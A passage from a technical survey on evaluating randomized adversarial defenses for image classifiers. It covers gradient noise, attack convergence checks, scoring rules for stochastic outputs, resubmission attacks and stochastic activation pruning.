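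With diffusion purification, gradients differ extremely from one random draw to the next. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, even the averaged gradient had a mean correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for the draw used at test time.

### How training and voting remove the apparent robustness

A defense with more randomness has another problem, since the network must still recognize the transformed images. Defenders usually train the network on such images until its predictions hardly depend on which transformation is drawn, a property called invariance. If the predictions did not depend on the transformation at all, the randomness would not hinder an attacker.

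Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional classification problem. The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input x follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The attacker can move x by up to ε. The best undefended classifier answers with the sign of x and is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Under attack, it classifies an input correctly only if the input lies more than ε from the boundary on the correct side, which has probability Φ(1 − ε).

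The defense adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance σ², then answers with the sign of x + θ − b. The boundary b starts at 0, and training can move it. Write Φ_s(u) for Φ(u/√(1 + σ²)). The shares of inputs classified correctly before and during an attack are

$$A(b)=\tfrac12\big[\Phi_s(b)+\Phi_s(2-b)\big],\qquad S(b)=\tfrac12\big[\Phi_s(b-\varepsilon)+\Phi_s(2-b-\varepsilon)\big]$$

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by S/A, the share of correctly classified inputs that survive the attack. With σ = 1 and ε = 1, the defense goes through three stages:

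1. The defender adds the noise and leaves the boundary at 0. Inputs with y = −1 are now centered exactly on the boundary, so half of them are wrong before any attack. Accuracy falls from 84.1% to 71.1%, but the surviving share rises from 59.4% to 70.4%.
2. The defender retrains the classifier, which moves the boundary to 1, midway between the shifted classes. Accuracy recovers to 76.0% and the surviving share falls to 65.8%.
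3. The defender takes a majority vote over many draws. For a fixed x, the quantity x + θ − 1 is centered on x, so most draws have the sign of x. The vote therefore gives the same answers as the undefended classifier, with 84.1% accuracy and a surviving share of 59.4%.

These percentages make the defense look more useful than it is, because S/A also rises when the classifier gets more inputs wrong to begin with. Robust accuracy in the usual sense is S, which counts all inputs. The formulas give S for other budgets as well:

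| Stage | S at ε = 0.5 | S at ε = 1 | S at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 69.1% | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| Noise added | 60.9% | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Boundary retrained | 63.8% | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| Majority vote | 69.1% | 50.0% | 30.9% |

At ε = 1, robust accuracy never changes. At ε = 0.5, the noise lowers it, and training and voting restore it. The noise helps only at ε = 1.5, where the attack pushes the undefended classifier's accuracy below 50% and the noise raises it by bringing the classifier's answers closer to random guessing.

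Averaging makes no difference in this example. The attacker's best move is to push x toward the other class for every θ, so one draw of θ gives the right direction. The apparent robustness comes from the defense's errors, so better gradient estimates would not remove it.

### What the theorem assumes

Gao and colleagues turn the example into a theorem, which says that robustness strictly falls as invariance rises. They define invariance as the probability that the defended and undefended classifiers agree. Their proof rests on four assumptions:

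- The defense only adds θ to the input, and the classifier answers with the sign of x + θ − b.
- Training increases invariance only by moving the boundary b.
- The defender votes only after training, and uses enough votes for the result to settle.
- θ has mean 1 and variance 1, and the attacker's budget is ε = 1.

Invariance and accuracy provably rise as b approaches 1, while S/A falls. Voting then raises invariance to 100% and returns accuracy and S/A to their values without the defense.

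The last assumption matters more than it seems to. At ε = 1, the two terms in S(b) always add to 1, so S is one half for every b and the surviving share is 1/(2A). Robustness then falls exactly when accuracy rises. Gao and colleagues say that the argument holds for any fixed ε, but when robust accuracy is measured over all inputs, whether it rises or falls depends on the budget, as the table shows.

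### The fine-tuning experiments

Gao and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in real networks by attacking each network before and after fine-tuning it on images processed by its own defense. One set of tests on Imagenette applied up to six BaRT transformations, such as blurring, swirling and added noise. After 30 rounds of fine-tuning, accuracy without an attack exceeded 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Stopping the training early did not preserve robustness at full accuracy, because most of the robustness disappeared before accuracy had fully recovered.

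These tests used 200 steps of APGD without EOT. Gao and colleagues argue that the attack's absolute strength doesn't matter, because they compare the same attack before and after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can make the gradients less noisy. They observed that networks trained on stronger noise produced smoother perturbations, and attributed this to smoother gradients. A single-draw attack may therefore succeed more often after fine-tuning partly because the gradients it uses are less noisy.

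A test on CIFAR-10 reduces this concern by averaging 20 draws at each of 100 steps. The attacker tried to make a network with Gaussian noise give one chosen label:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Attack success before | Accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 52.1% | 83.6% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 1.1% | 77.9% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 18.1% |
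| 1.00 | 10.1% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 12.3% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the networks with the strongest noise resisted the attack but could barely classify anything, so their resistance hardly counts as robustness.

After fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded less often at higher noise levels. Training on noise changes the network, not just the position of a boundary, and can make its predictions less sensitive to small perturbations. The theorem does not account for this possibility. The result is also compatible with the certificates of randomized smoothing, which Gao and colleagues accept as an exception. The smoothed classifier can be robust even though its noise does not hide the gradient from an attacker.

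### Defenses and attackers outside these tests

The trade-off concerns defenses that process the input. Gao and colleagues expect it to extend to other random defenses, but the two repeats on activation pruning and k-winners-take-all tested only whether averaging was necessary. They used at most six of BaRT's 25 transformations, and they could not test diffusion purification because attacking eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware.

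Both findings also assume a white-box attacker. An attacker who can only query the model and see its outputs has a harder task, because random outputs hide whether a small change to the image helped. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested attackers who repeated each query five or ten times and averaged the outputs. This reduced the protection from randomness even with the total number of queries fixed, which left the attacker only a fifth or a tenth as many updates. Noise in the network's internal features still gave some advantage. Gao and colleagues point out that a patient attacker may also be able to work out the transformation from the model's answers and average over it on a local copy, unless the defender keeps changing the distribution of the randomness.

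## How to tell that an attack has converged

An attack has converged when extra computation no longer lowers the defense's robust accuracy. For a stochastic defense, the evaluator has to check this separately for draws, steps and restarts, because each fixes a different problem. More draws reduce the noise in each step, but a pixel still can't reach its bound if the attack takes too few steps. More steps don't help if the pixel's gradient usually has the wrong sign in a single draw. Only a restart from a new random point is likely to get the attack out of a local maximum, where every small change lowers the loss even though a better image exists elsewhere within the budget.

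Most of the checks come from a guide by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and some go back to warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018. The guide recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack improves. It also recommends averaging over a defense's randomness, but has no matching test for the number of draws. The procedure below adds one:

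1. Fix the randomness to a single draw and confirm that the attack succeeds.
2. Restore the randomness and double m until robust accuracy stops falling.
3. Increase k, using smaller steps, and add restarts.
4. Plot the average loss during the attack.
5. Score the finished images on fresh draws.
6. Enlarge the perturbation budget until accuracy collapses.
7. Compare the result with attacks that do not use the defense's gradient.

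Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could pass every check on their list.

### Doubling the draws

If an attack fails even with the randomness fixed, gradient noise cannot be the reason, and the evaluator should look for a bug or an unusable gradient. *DIGN* reports that AutoAttack left its network with 37.4% accuracy when the noise was off and 70.0% when it was on. The attack therefore works on the underlying network, but the test cannot show how much of the 33-point difference is real protection and how much comes from noisy gradients.

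*DRIFT* provides a clear case of an attack that had not converged in draws. The defense passes each image through one of four small trained filters, chosen at random, before an ImageNet classifier sees it. The table shows the accuracy of one network under PGD:

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws | Drop from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% | 1.06 |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% | 3.71 |
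| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% | 5.82 |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% | 6.34 |

At 8/255, doubling the draws from 10 to 20 removed a quarter of the remaining accuracy, so there is no reason to think that 20 are enough. If each further doubling halved the drop, as the last one did, accuracy would settle near 12%, but three measurements are too few to establish that pattern. The main experiments used only five draws, and their accuracy of 56.7% for this network at 4/255 is 18 points higher than with 20 draws.

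An attacker can compute the exact average gradient for this defense without sampling, by weighting the gradient for each of the four filters by that filter's probability and summing the results. This takes less work per step than any attack in the table.

Without its final filtering stage, *DIGN* kept 74.9% accuracy at 5 draws, 70.3% at 20 and 68.7% at 30, so the attack had not converged either. With the filter, accuracy leveled off after 10 draws.

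A plateau like this is weak evidence because the averages may still be very noisy (discussed in the section on gradient variance). To check, the evaluator can compute two independent averages of m gradients at the same image and compare their signs. For a pixel with μ/σ = 0.1, the signs of two 20-draw averages agree only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. With 400 draws per average, they agree 96% of the time.

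### Running longer with smaller steps

On an adversarially trained network without randomness, *MemLoss* (2025) reports accuracy that barely changes with more PGD steps, from 52.23% after 40 steps to 52.13% after 200 and 52.10% after 500. On other models, short runs can be misleading. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an ensemble defense that its designers had attacked with only 10 steps. Running the attack for 100 steps reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%.

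Habibi and colleagues found that accuracy on their oscillator network kept falling as they raised the number of steps to 100, with five draws per step. They took the decline as a good sign because the attack kept finding new adversarial examples. The decline does suggest that the gradients are informative, but it also means that the attack had not converged, so the final accuracy of 76.1% is probably too high. Carlini and colleagues see little reason to stop at 100 steps, since few realistic attackers could run 100 but not 1,000.

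A noisy attack with large steps can stall well short of the bound, as the section on gradient variance showed. The evaluator should therefore try several step sizes at each run length before concluding that more steps do not help.

### Loss curves, restarts and fresh draws

Accuracy changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary, so it can stay flat while the attack is still making progress. A plot of the average loss shows that progress. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss so far and flag a run as not converged if its last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement.

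With a stochastic defense, the highest loss measured so far can rise by chance, even when the attack makes no progress. Suppose each measurement has normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. If the image never changes, the highest of 100 measurements will be about 2.5s above the true loss on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2s. The evaluator can avoid this by measuring the loss at every step on the same large set of random draws and using other draws for the gradients. Even then, a flat loss curve may mean only that the attack has reached a local maximum.

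Restarts address that problem, and Carlini and colleagues report that at least 10 random starting points have worked well. But restarts also give the attack more chances to succeed by luck on a single draw, as AutoAttack's early stopping does. The evaluator should choose the best restart using one set of draws and score it on another.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, warn that reporting the first success overstates an attack's strength. When they re-ran an earlier attack on a diffusion purifier and scored the saved images on a single new draw, the defense kept 55.5% accuracy, compared with the 46.9% originally reported. Other differences between the two evaluations may explain part of the gap. Scoring on new draws tests whether an attacked image still fools the defense, but it doesn't test whether a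 better attacked image exists.

### Larger budgets and attacks without gradients

With a budget of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays above chance, the attack is failing. This check detects useless gradients but easily misses weak ones, because a large budget makes up for many wrong steps. In the *DRIFT* table, accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows in every column. The five-draw attack therefore appears to work by this measure, although at 8/255 it left accuracy 19 points higher than the 20-draw attack did.

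An attacker who can compute gradients should do at least as well as one who can't. If a gradient-free attack succeeds where PGD fails, something is wrong with the gradients or with how the attack uses them. Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image, since averages can hide such cases.

When a gradient-free attack does worse than a gradient-based one on a randomized defense, the result is much less informative than the reverse. Habibi and colleagues' network kept 81.8% accuracy under the gradient-free Square attack and 76.6% under AutoAttack's gradient-based rand mode, and they described this as the expected order when gradients are informative. But the 2019 guide notes that randomized models are the most common type on which gradient-free attacks fail.

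An attack can fail even when the defense has removed no adversarial examples. A defense in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a random positive number. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so every adversarial example for the original network still works. Yet the defense considerably reduced the Square attack's success rate, even when the attacker averaged 10 queries for each measurement.

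Adversarial images made on a similar undefended network are often a better comparison because the gradients used to make them contain none of the defense's noise. Zhang and colleagues' shuffling defense for point clouds resisted EOT, but adversarial examples from the undefended network transferred to it well. Habibi and colleagues also ran transfer attacks and concluded that stronger adaptive attacks might lower their network's accuracy further.

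### A longer attack on purifiers for a shopping agent

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran several of these checks in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They tested two diffusion purifiers for an AI agent that reads a screenshot of an online shop and chooses one of five products. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, enough for a person to notice. Their main attack took 60 steps, with two noise draws per step, and differentiated through the whole purifier. The DC-4 purifier adds more noise to regions the model attends to, while G@0.2 adds the same amount everywhere.

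On 20 pages, Lin and colleagues extended the attack to 180 steps, reduced the step size and added a 100-step restart. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0% for DC-4 and from 95.0% to 80.0% for G@0.2. At the end of the longer run, using eight draws per step instead of two lowered DC-4's accuracy by another 2.5 points and left G@0.2's unchanged. Testing only the number of draws could therefore have suggested that the attack on G@0.2 had converged, even though a longer attack still had a large effect. Because they added the steps and the restart together, it is unclear which mattered more.

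They also re-scored the images from their main experiment on 32 fresh draws. Accuracy changed by at most 2.6 points, so lucky draws had not distorted those scores much.

The budget check used only 10 pages. DC-4's accuracy was 70% at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The rise from 70% to 75% amounts to half a page and is probably noise. The gray-image argument does not apply here, because the attacker controls only one of the five photos and the agent can still recognize the right product.

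### How many images a plateau needs

Robust accuracy is an estimate from a sample of test images. If the true value is p and the sample has n images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. Lin and colleagues tested a published purifier on 256 images and measured 69.5% accuracy, with an interval from 63.6% to 74.9%. The published figure of 74.5% was five points higher but still inside the interval.

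A convergence test is more precise than this because it compares two attacks on the same images, so only images whose result changes matter. Suppose the stronger attack breaks b images that the weaker one did not, and fails on c images that the weaker one broke. Accuracy falls by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 256 images, b = 8 and c = 3, accuracy falls by 2.0 points. The interval runs from a fall of 4.5 points to a rise of 0.6, so the evaluator can't tell whether the attack has converged.

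Even if no result changes, the stronger attack could still be slightly better. If it would break an extra share r of all images, the chance that a sample of n images contains none of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, which gives the last column below.

| Test images | 95% margin at 50% accuracy | Fall still possible if no result changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±21.9 points | 13.9 points |
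| 256 | ±6.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 512 | ±4.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 9,000 | ±1.0 point | 0.03 points |

Small falls can add up, so it is better to compare the first and last settings directly than to look only at neighboring ones. Going from 10 draws to 160 takes four doublings, and a fall of 1.2 points at each would total 4.8 points.

The drops in the *DRIFT* table are all close to multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of 189 images. If so, going from 10 draws to 20 broke a net 12 more images at 8/255 and two more at 1/255. The drop at 8/255 is unlikely to be chance unless many other images changed in both directions, but the drop at 1/255 is too small to show whether the attack had converged there.

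For Lin and colleagues' 20 pages, the 95% interval for the drop in G@0.2's accuracy is 2.5 to 30 points. The longer attack almost certainly lowered accuracy, but the true drop could be small or twice the measured one.

### Why more draws cannot reveal a biased gradient

Suppose each draw's gradient has an average error b, perhaps because the attacker used BPDA. If μ is the true average gradient, the estimate from m draws has an expected squared error of

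$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_m-\mu\|^2=\frac{V}{m}+\|b\|^2$$

Averaging more draws reduces the variance of the gradient estimate but not its bias. With a biased gradient, robust accuracy levels off as it would with a correct one, but at too high a value. In the earlier example of clipped gradients, more draws would only make the attack more likely to move the pixel the wrong way.

DiffPure's designers reported that their diffusion purifier kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with approximate gradients, and their results leveled off early as they added draws. Du and colleagues attacked the same type of purifier with exact gradients and 20 draws per step, and accuracy fell to 45.7%. The attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gained little from more than five draws, but it used a shortened copy of a purifier and became stronger when that copy had three denoising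 steps instead of one.

A more direct test for bias compares the computed gradient with the measured change in loss when the image moves slightly in some direction. *DRIFT* ran this test in random directions, using the same random draws of the defense on both sides of the image. It reported a median mismatch of 0.005 to 0.008 as evidence that the gradients were informative. But the median gradient length was 1.67. For a 224×224 color image, which has 150,528 pixel values, the slope in a random direction is typically about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. The mismatch was thus as large as the slope, and a computed gradient of zero would have matched the measured changes about as well.

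Moving along the computed gradient is a much stronger test, because the slope in that direction should equal the gradient's full length. Using the same random draws for both shifted images removes most of the noise from the comparison. However, it also hides the bias from a gradient term that is missing when the image affects the probabilities of the draws, as in activation pruning. To detect this bias, the evaluator has to sample new draws for each shifted image, and needs many more of them.

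## Scoring a classifier whose answers are random

A stochastic defense may classify the same attacked image correctly on one random draw and incorrectly on the next. Its robust accuracy therefore depends on how the evaluator counts mixed results, and this choice can change the score more than a better attack would. Take an image that the classifier gets right on 90% of draws. The defense has a 90% chance of withstanding one attempt but only a 35% chance of withstanding ten. A majority vote over 11 draws is right 99.97% of the time.

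### Four scores from one probability

For an attacked image, let p be the probability that the classifier gives the right answer on a fresh draw. The four common scores are:

- Single-draw accuracy. The evaluator classifies each image once. The result is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p.
- Mean accuracy. The evaluator classifies each image under several draws and records the share of right answers. The expected value is again p, but with less noise.
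- Worst-of-N accuracy. The image counts as correct only if all N draws give the right answer, which happens with probability $p^N$.
- Majority-vote accuracy. The image counts as correct if the right answer wins a vote over n draws. For odd n, this has probability

$$V_n(p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The score for a test set is the average over its images. The vote formula requires the right class to get more than half the votes. With more than two classes, the right class can win with fewer, so the true accuracy may be higher than the formula gives.

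Single-draw accuracy describes a system that answers from one draw and an attacker who gets one try. Mean accuracy is that system's success rate over many such attackers. Worst-of-N accuracy suits attackers who can retry and need to succeed only once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues) gives the example of a face-recognition login that allows five attempts, and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) points out that senders of spam or phishing messages can retry as often as they like. Majority-vote accuracy describes a service that runs the whole defense n times for every request.

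| Right answers per draw, p | Ten tries in a row | Majority of 11 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 24.7% |

Voting helps on images the classifier usually gets right and hurts on the others. Du and colleagues saw both effects when they averaged a diffusion purifier's outputs over 50 draws instead of using one. Accuracy on clean images rose from 89.0% to 93.3%, but accuracy under one of their exact-gradient attacks fell from 45.7% to 42.8%.

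Mean accuracy alone does not determine the other scores. Suppose one defense classifies each image correctly on 90% of draws, while another always classifies the same 90% of images correctly and the rest incorrectly. Both have a mean accuracy of 90%. The first has a worst-of-ten accuracy of 35% and an accuracy of 99.97% under a vote of 11, while the second scores 90% on both. An evaluator needs to know how p, the probability of a correct answer, varies across images to predict the effect of retries or voting.

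Kassis and colleagues call it statistically invalid to test an attacked image on one draw, because a single answer cannot determine p. This is right for an individual image, but over a test set, one draw per image gives an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of mean accuracy. The draws add a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√S for S images, which is 6.5 percentage points for 60 images and 1.6 for 1,000. In three trials on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues measured single-draw accuracies of 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. With 50 draws per image, the three accuracies were between 55.0% and 58.3%.

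### The case for scoring a stable average

*Stochastic Security* argues that a fair evaluation should score the defense's average output, not its individual answers. Its defense averages the classifier's logits over many purified copies of an image. With infinitely many copies, the answer would no longer depend on chance. The paper treats this ideal classifier as the real defense, and an average over finitely many copies as an approximation to it. An attack then succeeds only if it changes the ideal classifier's answer. A wrong answer based on a few copies might be due to chance, since even an unaltered image could produce one.

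The paper found many images whose predicted label kept changing when the defense averaged about 10 draws but stayed correct with about 150. A simple model shows why. Let Δ be the average gap between the right class's logit and the next highest, and s the standard deviation of that gap from draw to draw. If the average over H draws is roughly normal, it gives the wrong answer with probability

$$\Phi\Big(-\frac{\sqrt H\,\Delta}{s}\Big)$$

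where Φ is the normal distribution function. For Δ/s = 0.2, the chance of an error is 42% with one draw, 26% with 10 and 0.7% with 150. But if Δ/s is only 0.05, even 150 draws give a wrong answer 27% of the time. The number of draws needed grows with the square of s/Δ, so no fixed number can settle every borderline image.

Averaging 150 draws at every attack step would be too slow, so the evaluation checks for success in two stages. Each step averages 15 draws to compute the gradient and check whether the label has changed. If the label is wrong, the evaluator classifies the image again with 150 draws. The image counts as broken only if the second label is also wrong. Otherwise the attack continues.

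The second check greatly reduces the number of lucky breaks but does not eliminate them. The main CIFAR-10 evaluation ran 50 attack steps from each of five starting points, for a total of 250 steps. If every step triggered a second check and an image had a 0.1% chance of failing each one, it would have about a 22% chance of failing at least once. The paper acknowledges that some of the breaks in its longer attacks probably came from leftover randomness.

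The score also applies only to a service that averages about 150 copies. In this defense, each copy goes through 1,500 purification steps, so one answer takes 225,000 steps. A company that purified each image only once to save time could not claim the same accuracy. In its system, a wrong answer caused by an unlucky draw counts as an error, and an attacker who benefits from it has succeeded.

### The attacker who submits the same image again

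*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* considers an attacker who submits the same image until the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker needs only the label that comes back, not gradients or a new perturbation for each try. Several attackers can also share the work. The paper calls this weakness the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in.

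If a randomized classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$ and its draws are independent, it labels the image correctly on all $N$ of an attacker's tries with probability $p^N$. If the defender instead picks one draw at random and uses it for every request, the classifier is either right on every try or wrong on every try, so the probability that it is right on all of them stays at $p$. Since $p^N < p$ when $0 < p < 1$ and $N \geq 2$, fresh randomness makes the defense weaker on average against this attacker. A fixed draw can still do worse on an individual image if the defender happens to pick one that misclassifies it.

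The paper tested this on randomized smoothing:

1. For each CIFAR-10 test image, the team classified 100,000 noisy copies with the base network.
2. They shuffled the 100,000 labels, divided them into groups of n and took the most common label in each group as one answer from the defense. With n = 100, this gave 1,000 answers per image.
3. They used the share of right answers as p and calculated the chance of surviving repeated tries.
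4. For comparison, they built a deterministic version that used the same n noise patterns for every request.

As the number of tries rose, the deterministic version's accuracy stayed constant while the randomized version's fell below it, at every vote size tested, including 100. The only noise added to the test images was the defense's own, so the experiment measures how often repeated tries alone produce an error. An attacker who first optimized the image would start from a lower p.

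The comparison has two limits as a guide to smoothing in practice. The experiment always took the most common label, but the standard method can decline to answer when the vote is close. Declining would turn some errors into refusals, which are often less useful to an attacker. The deterministic version also loses smoothing's mathematical guarantee, because an attacker who knows the fixed noise patterns can optimize against them directly.

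An attacker can also retry against a system that votes. If each answer comes from a vote over n draws, the defender survives N tries with probability $V_n(p)^N$. At p = 0.9, an attacker needs seven tries for a better-than-even chance of success against single draws, and more than 2,300 against a vote of 11. At p = 0.6, however, three tries are enough even against the vote. Voting therefore protects images with a comfortable margin, but an attacker who can find borderline images needs only a few tries.

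### Estimating the risk of many tries from a few trials

An evaluator who wants to know the chance of surviving M tries has to estimate $p^M$ from a limited number of trials. Wang and colleagues proved two results about this. Suppose the evaluator runs N trials on an image and s of them give the right answer. The maximum likelihood estimate of p is s/N, so the corresponding estimate of $p^M$ is $(s/N)^M$. They proved that this estimate is too high on average when N is at most M. In fact, the function $x^M$ is convex for M ≥ 2, so Jensen's inequality gives

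$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac sN\Big)^M\Big]\;\ge\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac sN\Big]\Big)^M=p^M$$

for any number of trials. The next table shows the size of the error for p = 0.9 and M = 10, where the true chance of survival is 35%.

| Trials, N | Average estimate of surviving ten tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 37% |

With one trial, s/N is either 0 or 1, so raising it to the tenth power doesn't change it. The evaluator therefore reports the chance of surviving one try as if it were the chance of surviving ten.

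Their other result is that an unbiased estimate exists if and only if N is at least M. The best one, meaning the one with the lowest variance for every p, is

$$\widehat{p^M}=\binom{s}{M}\Big/\binom{N}{M}$$

This is the share of all possible groups of M trials in which every answer was right. When N = M, there is only one group, and the formula reduces to the worst-of-M score. With more trials, it averages over many groups, which reduces the noise. Fewer than M trials can't give an unbiased estimate of $p^M$, because the expected value of any estimate based on N trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, which cannot equal $p^M$ for every p if M is larger than N.

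Wang and colleagues checked the result on the five-attempt login example. Estimates from one trial clearly understated the attacker's chance of success, and estimates from two trials varied widely. With about five or more trials, the estimates were stable and accurate. They recommend that evaluators run at least as many trials as the attacker will get attempts.

Wang and colleagues also report that, for the diffusion purifier DiffPure, a single trial overestimates the chance of surviving ten tries by 17.9 points. But the figures printed beside this claim, an estimate of 41.7% and a true value of 59.6%, show an underestimate. Their theorem rules that out, and in their conference slides they say that a single trial underestimates the risk from resubmission. The figures may have been swapped, or they may be the attacker's success rates instead of the defender's, but the gap is 17.9 points either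 way.

In their main results, DiffPure's mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no attack was 91.0%, but its worst-of-ten accuracy was 76.6%. The expected score from a single trial is the mean accuracy, so scoring each image once overstates worst-of-ten accuracy by 14.4 points on average here. If all images had the same p, a mean of 91.0% would imply a worst-of-ten accuracy of only 39%, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of images.

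Under their attack, DiffPure's worst-of-ten accuracy was 22.7%. An evaluator should compare this with its worst-of-ten accuracy without an attack, which was 76.6%. Comparing it with the clean mean accuracy of 91.0% would mean blaming the attack for errors that repeated tries produce by themselves.

### When an attack keeps its first lucky success

Many attacks, like AutoAttack, test each candidate image and stop at the first misclassification. With a randomized classifier, this creates selection bias, because the evaluator picks an image because the classifier happened to get it wrong once, then counts that same wrong answer as evidence that the attack worked. The image may be hardly more likely to be misclassified than the ones before it.

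Testing each candidate on several draws doesn't necessarily help. In the evaluation by Kassis and colleagues, an attack ran for up to 100 steps and succeeded under the worst-of-ten rule if any of ten purified copies was misclassified at any step, which gave it up to 1,000 chances. If the attack made no progress and each copy kept a 99.9% chance of being classified correctly, the image would have a 99% chance of surviving ten tries but only a 37% chance of surviving all 1,000.

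A majority vote at every step has the same problem in a milder form. If an image's p stays at 0.7, the chance that at least six of ten draws are wrong is about 5%. Over 100 steps, the vote is almost certain to misclassify the image at least once. The choice of scoring rule still makes a large difference. One attack by Kassis and colleagues left DiffPure with 17.2% accuracy under the worst-of-ten rule and 39.5% under a majority vote.

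Wang and colleagues test ten new draws at each iteration, and their pseudocode returns the lowest score from the whole run. They argue that this leaks no information because every test uses draws the attack has not seen. Each score is therefore unbiased on its own, but the lowest of many such scores is too low on average. An image that stays at p = 0.99 has a 90% chance of surviving ten draws, but less than a 1% chance of surviving all 500 draws in a 50-iteration run. If their experiments followed the pseudocode, the accuracies under attack are somewhat too low. The accuracies without an attack are unaffected.

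Stopping at the first failure is valid if the attacker really submits every candidate to the live system. For example, someone sending thousands of slightly different spam images may need only one to get through. The evaluator should then state that the attacker had 1,000 tries rather than ten. Such a score is far too pessimistic for a login page that locks after five attempts.

The solution is to search for an image and test it separately. The attacker runs the attack to the end and saves one image, such as the final one or the one with the highest average loss. The evaluator then classifies that image using new draws that weren't used to choose it. When Du and colleagues re-scored an earlier attack this way (see the previous section), accuracy rose from the reported 46.9% to 55.5% with one new draw per image, and to 61.6% when they averaged 50 draws. The increase from one draw to 50 suggests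 that the defense still classified many of these images correctly on most draws.

Early stopping can also make the attack weaker. In an example that Du and colleagues plotted, the loss at the first misclassification was much lower than the loss the attack reached later. An attack that stops there records a success, but the image it saves is less likely to fool the classifier on the next random draw than an image from later in the attack.

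Re-scoring takes little time compared with the attack. For a purifier that takes 1,500 steps per image, Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per image to re-score a saved result, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation. If the evaluator stores the label and logits from every new draw, the same data can provide all four scores. The share of right answers gives the mean accuracy, the formula from Wang and colleagues gives the chance of surviving any number of tries up to the number of draws, and grouping the labels gives the accuracy of a vote. Only an average like the one in *Stochastic Security* requires the logits.

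Papers often don't make their scoring rule clear, which makes their scores hard to compare. According to Kassis and colleagues, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tests the final image on 20 draws and counts the attack as successful if the classifier is wrong on any of them, yet groups the result with single-draw scores. For an image that is classified correctly with probability p = 0.9 on each draw, the expected score is 90% under single-draw scoring and 12% under the 20-draw rule.

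## Noise in activations and weights

Other defenses put the randomness in the network's activations or weights, often in combination with adversarial training. Adversarial training gives real robustness by itself, so isolating the effect of the noise requires comparing the network with a similar one trained without noise. In several such comparisons, most or all of the noise's advantage disappeared once the attack was strong enough.

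### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon and colleagues apply pruning to a trained network without retraining it. For a layer with activations h_j, the method works as follows:

1. Give each activation the probability $p_j = |h_j| / \sum_i |h_i|$.
2. Sample r activations with these probabilities, allowing repeats.
3. Set every activation that the sample missed to 0.
4. Divide each of the others by its chance of appearing at least once, $q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r$.

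The division keeps the average of each activation at h_j. In most of the experiments, r equals the number of activations in the layer.

Each activation is in effect multiplied by a random factor, which is 1/q_j if the activation survives and 0 if it doesn't. If the attacker holds the sampled pattern and its scaling fixed, the gradient passing back through that activation is multiplied by the same factor. The factor has a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 − q_j)/q_j, which gives the following values for a large layer:

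| Activation, relative to the layer's average | Chance of surviving | Factor if it survives | Standard deviation of the factor | Standard deviation of the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 100.5 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

Pruning a small activation therefore adds little noise to the network's output but a great deal to the gradient.

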